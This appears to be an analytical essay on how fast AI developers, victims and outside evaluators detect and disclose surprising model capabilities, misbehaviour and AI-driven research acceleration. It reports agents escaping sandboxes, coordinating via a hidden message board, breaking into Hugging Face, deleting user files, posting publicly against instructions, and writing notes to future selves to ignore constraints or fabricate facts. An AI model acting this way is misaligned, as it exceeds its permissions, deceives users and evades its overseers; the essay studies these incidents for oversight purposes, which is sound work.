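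The ability was partly new to OpenAI too. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and compared their conduct to coordinated attacks by human groups. A test that gives one agent one target wouldn't measure this kind of coordination.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise infrastructure during hacking evaluations. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. That change presumably affects mostly how often the models attempt a compromise, so a developer could make incidents very rare while leaving the model about as good at hacking as before. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

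In most of the other 2026 cases, the developers were surprised that models acted against instructions. The actions themselves, such as posting on a website or uploading a file, are easy for a current model.

An incident can also cause harm without revealing anything new. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, so anyone who had read the warning already knew the model might do this.

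### The 2026 cases

The table covers incidents that came to public attention in 2026, including one that happened in late 2025. A dash means the step doesn't clearly apply.

| Event | First to notice | Developer aware | Victim or government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use an internal software repository as a message board, from 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Some staff from late May, but not the leaders of incident response in early July | – | August |
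| OpenAI's long-running model gets around restrictions during limited internal use, some weeks or more before 20 July | OpenAI staff | During that use | – | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's models breach outside organisations during evaluations, from April | Anthropic, in a review begun on 23 July | Late July | Unclear | 30 July |
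| Incident involving OpenAI's models and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 18 June | Unclear | August | Government told on 10 September | Unclear |
| Google incident, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 19 September |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts, date unclear | Unclear | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | Unclear | 4 September, by outside researchers |
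| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it, October 2025 | OpenAI, date unclear | Unclear | – | 16 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents share files through a public website, April | OpenAI, date unclear | Unclear | – | 16 September |

The reported dates for the Medicare and Google incidents leave several steps unclear, so those two cases count for less in what follows.

### Hugging Face

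Discovery took days, counted from the break-in. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, caught the intrusion, and the company had told law enforcement and the public by 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

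Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The staff then ran an open-weight model on their own machines and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they thought would usually have taken days.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was only asking, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert while agents were attacking its internal systems, activity that had played no part in the break-in. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of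 an OpenAI server, so they might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, though perhaps later.

For four days, the public knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but the company that built the system didn't know it was theirs. This case doesn't fit the usual picture, in which a developer learns first and decides when to tell everyone else.

The count looks much worse if it starts with the agents' readiness to get around restrictions. OpenAI's report lists these dates before the attack:

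- **8 May:** an agent in training tries to get internet access that it isn't supposed to have, and fails.
- **12 May:** an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file, which begins the message board.
- **26 May:** agents succeed in reaching the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advise that it needn't stop.
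- **5 July:** after an outage, responders find that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of the repository. They take it offline.
- **7 July:** hacking evaluations resume.
- **11 July:** the agents break into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had evidence of the behaviour almost as soon as it worked, but the company took another 55 days, until 20 July, to find that its agents had probably attacked someone. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

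The warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, since an agent leaving notes for other agents looks more odd than dangerous, and responders deal with many false alarms. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working, and that some were rewarded for it. A developer can measure an increase like that during training without guessing what one strange note means.

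Independent confirmation took longer than OpenAI's own disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to produce it. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her and called it "a major warning shot". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including which training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

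### Old events found in the logs

Anthropic reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI's announcement, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest of its own incidents. It disclosed what it had found a week later, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic would presumably have started the review even later if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders in its own systems.

The reported Medicare dates show a more even split between the time to discovery and the time to disclosure. Six to eleven weeks passed before OpenAI became aware of the event in August, and another 10 to 40 days before it told the Australian government. By then, OpenAI was using its newest methods to review millions of past training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. That review may have led to the August discovery, though OpenAI could also have learned of the event some other way. Google's incident was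 publicly confirmed 16 to 20 weeks after it happened.

In the table, delays seem to last days when the victim or the developer's own monitoring notices an event, and months when someone reviews the logs afterwards. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases fit this pattern. The Medicare and Google delays are about as long as expected for log reviews, but it's unclear who noticed those events first, so these cases can't confirm the pattern.

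The pattern probably has more to do with how often anyone reads the logs than with the logs themselves. If a company read all its transcripts every week, it would find an event three or four days after it happened, on average. The delay grows to months when a company does a single review, prompted by someone else's news, of everything since the spring. Delays also depend on how noticeable the event is. Agents set off alarms when they knock out a server or break into a company with good monitoring, but not when they upload one file to a public website. Less noticeable events would take longer to find even if every company used the same methods.

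Reading transcripts more often won't help if reviewers don't know what to look for. OpenAI says that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records after the attack. So a company could flag a transcript in August that it had cleared in June. Reviews of written reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

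OpenAI's message board is the clearest exception to the pattern, since noticing it early didn't lead people to understand it early. The pattern describes how long detection takes better than it describes the steps that must follow.

The German wiki is another exception. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report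 that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks by then. Although the evidence was publicly available, the public learned of the episode only because a few outsiders looked for it.

### A model that passed its tests and then misbehaved

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, reports that during limited internal use the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

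Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Once, OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was supposed to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submitting them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked the submission.

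It is hard to tell whether the new model was more capable than earlier ones or only more persistent. OpenAI says earlier models didn't find a way out because they gave up. They may have been able to do it if someone had made them continue for an hour. If so, the new model's persistence had the same effect as better elicitation, and a tester who had pushed the older models harder would have discovered the ability sooner. Or the new model may have been better at finding weaknesses. Running the old models with instructions not to give up would help settle the question.

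The contest entry also publicly revealed some of the model's research ability before OpenAI explained anything. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records used its method. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, found the submission, built on it and credited it.

OpenAI gives no dates for the failures, the pause or the repairs, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay. The disclosure delay was at least several weeks, because the failures came before the pause and access had been back for "several weeks" when the post appeared on 20 July. Limited use exposed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed, and staff could respond before many people were using the model. OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment. But the submission had reached the public internet before staff responded,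 so the limits on the deployment were weaker than they sounded.

When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the replay tested only known failures, and the safeguards may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

### OpenAI's promise to report sooner

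On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Pearl's *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (2026), one report describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to its future self to ignore its constraints, in 27 summaries of its own work. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol instructed its future self to invent missing historical information for a user and admit this only if asked. OpenAI cautioned that these are individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

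Some of the incidents were months old by the time they were published. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the uploaded citation to October 2025, at least ten months before publication, and the file sharing between agents to April 2026, at least four and a half months before. OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours in the six months before publication. If that is right, the company did not notice the October upload for at least four and a half months, until mid-March 2026 at the earliest.

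To explain slow disclosure, OpenAI said it had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the system card of a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The delay then depends on when the next report or release comes out, however clear the evidence is.

Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It will do so even if it hasn't yet explained or fixed the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that complex cases have no fixed deadline, and that OpenAI says the Hugging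 Face attack would have been one of these. OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

The framework might have made more difference to how soon the warning signs were disclosed. If someone on the team that saw the message board had flagged it on 26 May and started the clock, a six-day deadline would have made it public by 3 June and a 12-day deadline by 11 June, a month before the break-in. Other companies could then have checked their own logs weeks earlier than Anthropic did. But this depends on someone recognising that a strange observation is worth flagging, which is the step that failed.

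The framework is also voluntary, and existing legal duties to report some kinds of incident may not cover episodes like the wiki. OpenAI has said it wants shared criteria for what to disclose and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

The framework's main limit for unexpected capability jumps is that it covers only misalignment, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. If a model turned out to be far better than anyone expected at designing toxins, and showed this by doing exactly what a tester asked, there would be no misalignment to report, and neither the six-day nor the 12-day deadline would apply.

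## Rapid progress inside a laboratory that automates its research

A developer can be surprised by how fast its models are improving, as well as by what a particular model can do or does unprompted. Unexpectedly fast progress is harder to notice, because someone has to compare several models over time to see it.

Developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some people expect this to become a loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. An AI-driven acceleration is an increase in the pace of AI progress that would not have happened if staff had worked without AI. A company's pace can also rise because it hires more researchers or buys more chips, and an alarm based on overall pace would go off in any of these cases. Anthropic therefore distinguishes AI-driven acceleration from the other kinds in its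 system card for Mythos Preview.

Nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without AI, so staff have to estimate it. Anthropic first checks whether its overall pace has risen. If it has, staff have to find out why. If it hasn't, the company takes that as good evidence that AI isn't speeding things up. This check could fail if good ideas were getting harder to find while AI was making researchers faster, because the two effects might cancel out and the overall pace would look normal while AI's share of the work grew.

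### More code, more output and faster progress

The most quoted figures about AI in AI research measure code output, not the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

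A real gain in productivity may do little to speed up development of the next model. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says nobody would have done it otherwise, so it didn't save anyone four years, and it probably didn't bring the next model much closer.

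Work that AI speeds up also has to wait for work that it doesn't. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI makes a share s of a project k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose half of a research project is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into a similar bottleneck, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

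A single strong model isn't enough to show that a developer's progress has accelerated. The developer may have one very good idea, build a much better model with it and then go back to its old pace. Telling this apart from a lasting change requires seeing how much the next few models improve.

### Why insiders might notice late

People inside the company have far more information than anyone else, but they have no direct measure of how fast its research is progressing. A model's help with research shows up in test scores only once the models it helped build are finished, and by then the company may have been working faster for months. There are also few frontier models, so a trend may rest on a handful of data points.

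Researchers can't rely only on their own sense of how fast they are working. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging their own speed.

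That trial makes overestimates look like the main danger, but staff could also underestimate progress. After seeing a few exciting claims turn out to be wrong, they may reasonably discount the next one, which could be true.

### How Anthropic looked for an acceleration in April 2026

The system card for Mythos Preview contains the most detailed public attempt to find out whether AI was speeding up a developer's research. Anthropic set its threshold at the point where models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or where automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The threshold was meant to be reached early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast.

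To measure the pace, it built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from the study of exams. It places models and tests on one scale, so that a model's ability θ and a test's difficulty b can be compared directly. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty succeeds half the time. The main advantage is that models needn't all take the same tests. Anthropic fitted the index to roughly 300 models, using mostly its own tests. It then kept only the models that had advanced its own frontier and drew one straight line through the earlier ones and another through the later ones:

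slope ratio = (index points gained per month recently) / (index points gained per month before)

Anthropic tried three earlier models as the dividing point and got its range of 1.86 to 4.3. One strong model can produce a spread like this. In an invented example, a developer finishes a model every six months. The first four score 100, 106, 112 and 118, and the fifth scores 130. If the dividing point is the fourth model, progress rises from 6 points every six months to 12, a ratio of 2. If it is the third, recent progress averages 9 points, and the ratio is 1.5.

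Neither number shows whether the developer has sped up permanently. If the sixth model scores 136, the fifth was a one-off, and if it scores 142, the faster pace has lasted for at least two models. Anthropic was in this position in April. It acknowledged that it didn't know whether the bend would continue and that the bend's size depended heavily on the choice of tests and method.

Anthropic concluded that the bend did not come from an AI-driven doubling, and gave four reasons:

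1. **People made the advances.** Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible for the gains it could identify, who confirmed that AI models had given them no significant help.
2. **The slope looks backward.** It reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so only earlier models could have contributed to it.
3. **Productivity doesn't convert directly into progress.** Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but ideas also need computing power to test them at scale.
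4. **Early claims shrank.** In the first weeks of use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Each turned out to be real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind.

The first reason is the most direct and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic kept the details private because they would help competitors, though it gave some outside reviewers more information.

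The second reason matters most for detection. Even if AI had caused the whole bend, the models responsible would have been Mythos Preview's predecessors. Mythos Preview's own effect on research couldn't appear in the index until Anthropic had finished later models. So however well the index worked, it could not have given early warning about the model Anthropic was assessing. For that, Anthropic had to rely on what staff saw when they used the model.

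Anthropic published only part of the calculation in the third reason. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through this route would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power, that power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 1.3 times. This formula is a simple guess at Anthropic's method, but it shows how a company could have very productive staff and still be far from doubling its pace of progress. The fourfold figure may also be too high. It is the approximate median from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

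Anthropic acknowledged a bias in the fourth reason, because it followed up only the positive claims. The check would have missed any help from the model that nobody had claimed as a breakthrough. There were still good grounds for scepticism. In one session, the model was asked to make some code faster and ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try for a lucky measurement. Counting experiments would have overstated how productive that session was.

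Together, the reasons make a decent case that AI had not doubled Anthropic's pace by April. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic began publishing its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 0 means no AI involvement, at level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find the problem, solve it and put the solution into use without help.

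In August 2026, Claude worked at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", in 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time.

The index has risen steeply, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast the work gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and save money but still finish its next model on the same date. The index could also miss an acceleration if the important gains came from a few people using AI in a narrow but crucial area. Anthropic considered that possibility for Mythos Preview and thought it unlikely, partly because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models.

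The ratings are uncertain too. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-produced work. If the newer models that do the rating score the same work higher, that could account for some of the rise from February to August.

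OpenAI made a similar claim in early September, in an update on its efforts to automate research that Ghaffary mentions alongside Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it. This too describes what AI can do for researchers, but it doesn't show outsiders whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before.

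The harder part to automate is probably deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when they had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those.

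### What METR found by November

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside study of whether a leading developer was speeding up. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and using data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one at the earlier pace.

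METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR's wider range for the overall speedup, which allows for more than statistical error, was 1.3 to 3 times.

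METR's ratio is near the bottom of the range Anthropic reported in April. The bend was already visible in the spring, so what changed after that was mainly that more models followed Mythos Preview and the explanation changed from human ideas to AI. Each explanation could have been right when it was given, because METR found that AI's contribution had grown.

In informal Slack polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The formula used above turns a 12-fold individual gain into an overall speedup of about 1.6, close to METR's figure, though that may be a coincidence. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

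METR also listed reasons the index could be misleading. It covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than it is in general. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the current figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

Outsiders had some warning of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have said that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the internal models ruled out that reading.

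METR referred to three of these as Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The report therefore came out 14 to 18 weeks after Model 2 finished training. METR had access from mid-August, so an outside group with permission could learn within weeks what everyone else learned in November. Anthropic's public risk report, from August, hadn't given everyone else the same information. METR, which had read both the public and private versions, wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

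People disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought it already had. By the rough arithmetic above, AI's contribution falls just short of a doubling, but the policy gives doubling only as an example, and the uncertainty in METR's figures is much larger than the shortfall. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

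The size of the speedup also surprised people who study the subject professionally. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Could a large jump happen before outsiders know?

These figures bear on an older argument about secrecy:

1. A developer's most capable models exist inside the company first, and some may stay there.
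2. Those models speed up research on their successors.
3. Nobody outside the company measures the models or the pace of the research.
4. Therefore a developer could get far ahead of what outsiders believe before any of them find out.

The first premise is partly true by definition, since every model is internal before it is released. The dispute is about how long models stay internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect some of the best future systems to stay internal for as long as they are in use. They give two economic reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company internally than it would earn from customers. And if the first company to build a far more capable AI wins most of the market, selling its best model early would only help its rivals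 catch up.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence is thin, because companies reveal little about their internal models. They found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. They also cite an Anthropic employee who claimed that the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that a company can have a new capability for half a year before the public sees it, though neither model was doing much AI research.

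For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected companies to release them, and six gave mixed answers, some of whom thought it would vary by company. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so these proportions are a rough guide at best. As reasons to keep models internal, twelve interviewees mentioned protecting a lead over competitors, and ten mentioned that computing power used to serve customers can't also be used for research.

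Support for the second premise has become much stronger since those interviews, at least for Anthropic. But a speedup of about two times is at the low end of some estimates. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based estimates that automation could multiply the pace of progress by 2 to 20. It also describes the view of Tom Davidson, of the nonprofit Forethought Research, that a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI as good as its top researchers. OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework that a burst of gains could come too fast for people to anticipate and react to.

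The third premise was close to true when Stix and colleagues wrote. They pointed out that outsiders had no oversight of what internal systems could access, and that companies might discover a model's abilities by using it, without first testing it systematically. By late 2026 the premise was too strong, because METR had spent 11 weeks examining one company's unreleased models and Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations.

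METR could look inside Anthropic because the company invited it, and Anthropic could remove nonpublic information before publication. According to Infobae, METR wrote that the company had cut most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, since a warning about acceleration would defeat its purpose if it sped everyone up. But the cuts leave the public knowing roughly how fast Anthropic is moving and not much about why, which people would need to know to forecast next year's pace.

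### Money, leaks and computing power

Critics of the argument think companies can't afford to withhold their best models. Ten of the interviewees mentioned financial pressure, and the founder of a startup told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive", because companies have to raise huge sums every year and show investors growing revenue. This pressure is surely strong, but a company can relieve it by selling a weaker model. One PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to produce cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic's case fits this quite well. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, when the pressure to show off its products must have been intense, and it still had unreleased models that changed how its progress looked.

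Leaks and boasting also make it less likely that a very capable model could stay secret for years. Staff change jobs and talk, and the first public news of Mythos Preview came from a leaked draft. Companies like to announce milestones, as OpenAI did with its intern. But a leak that a strong model exists is much less useful for spotting an acceleration, which requires dated, comparable scores from several models. Outsiders may not believe a boast either, since a company gains from seeming to be ahead. thezvi complains that many outsiders were surprised by METR's report even though people inside the companies had been openly warning about fast progress.

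OpenAI has recognised that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers don't share what they know about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But a company with a large lead may not share that knowledge, since that is when it has the most to lose by sharing.

The last reply is that computing power limits how fast research can go, whether people or AIs do it. Eleven of the people Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned this as a possible limit. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to run expensive experiments, and a million AI researchers would have to queue for the same chips. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, recovered 97% of the possible improvement on one safety research problem, compared with about 23% for two researchers working for a week, but the result did not transfer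 cleanly to full-size models.

METR's findings weaken the argument that computing power limits the pace of progress, at least at present speeds. The pace roughly doubled without any faster growth in training compute, so computing power hadn't limited it to the old rate. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Computing power could still be a limit at ten times the old pace. A chip shortage would also make it harder for outsiders to see new models, because scarce chips are one of the main reasons to keep a research model off the market.

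### How much progress outsiders could miss

How far outsiders fall behind depends on the delay and the pace together:

progress missed = disclosure delay × pace, as a multiple of the old pace

With a disclosure delay of six weeks, outsiders miss six weeks of ordinary progress when a developer is moving at its usual speed. If it is moving four times as fast, the same six weeks hide 24 weeks' worth. Here are the figures for that delay and for one as long as GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI:

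| Disclosure delay | At the old pace | At twice the pace | At four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6 weeks of progress | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Six months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A company whose progress keeps accelerating could meet every reporting deadline it has promised and still leave the public further behind each year. To keep the gap constant, it would have to shorten its reporting time in proportion to the speedup. METR's estimate roughly matches the middle column, and the top of its range is below four times the old pace.

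The table leaves out the time a developer needs to recognize that its own progress has sped up. Suppose staff need to see three new models to tell a lasting acceleration from one strong model, and a new model arrives every two months. They then need about six months to be sure. In that time, the company makes a year of ordinary progress at twice the old pace, or two years at four times the old pace. If outsiders hear six weeks later, they are about 15 months of ordinary progress behind in the first case and two and a half years behind in the second.

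The wait would be longer if AI's contribution grew gradually, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, because the first models would be barely above the old trend. It would be shorter if models came more often. Anthropic's three unreleased models all finished training within four months of one another, so a company that trained models at that rate could have its three points in much less than half a year.

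A developer could also score training snapshots on the same index, without waiting for finished models, and compare them with snapshots from the same stage of earlier training runs. This might show a change of pace several weeks sooner. It could also test AI's contribution directly, as METR did with the 16 programmers, by randomly choosing which research projects may use the newest model and measuring how much faster they finish. The test would deny staff on the other projects their best tool, which a company racing its competitors may not want to do.

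## Which actors notice first

Signs that Anthropic was speeding up reached its staff first, then METR, then the public. But the developer isn't always the first to know. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken into its servers four days before OpenAI knew that the system was its own.

Different people may be the first to hold evidence of an ability, to recognise that the model has it and that this is out of the ordinary, and to tell someone outside their own group. Here, "noticing first" means being the first to hold evidence, which is when the detection delay ends. By that definition, an OpenAI team noticed its agents' secret message board first, in late May, although it took weeks for anyone at the company to recognise how serious it was.

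The same definitions work for a model's unexpected behaviour, as well as for its abilities.

### Developers

Developers can test every snapshot, including versions without safeguards, and can read transcripts from training. They are good at finding abilities they already have a test for, but worse at finding uses no one on the team would think of or odd events in records nobody reads.

Announcing a dangerous ability can earn a developer publicity and a reputation for honesty, but it can also attract regulators' attention and give rivals ideas. Outsiders therefore have reason to suspect developers of either hiding such abilities or exaggerating them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts dismissed the cautious release of strong hacking models as marketing.

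Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer noticing first. According to Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, Anthropic's leaders became worried after testers used the model to uncover critical bugs that would normally take the world's best hackers to find. Both the testers and the leaders knew of this ability before the public had heard of the model.

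Part of the skill may have been available to outsiders all along, though. Nolan describes research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that free, openly available models could have detected several of the flaws Anthropic highlighted, including some decades old. But AISLE's researchers gave the models only the pieces of code they already knew contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and then proving that they could be exploited, which Anthropic claimed its model had done by itself. Still, an outsider could have split a large program into pieces and fed each one to a small model. Hardly anyone seems to have known how well this might work until Anthropic's announcement gave them a reason to try.

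### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can compare models from several companies, and they have less reason than a developer to want a particular result. But those who test unreleased models depend on the developer's goodwill and usually get little time. There is no well-documented case of an outside tester with early access finding a surprising ability that the developer had missed.

Evaluators at the AI research lab Transluce seem to have noticed something first, using data on the open web that they needed no permission to study. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce published its findings on 25 September 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI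 had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office and failed. The data also revealed new details about activity that others had already identified, and Transluce took these to OpenAI.

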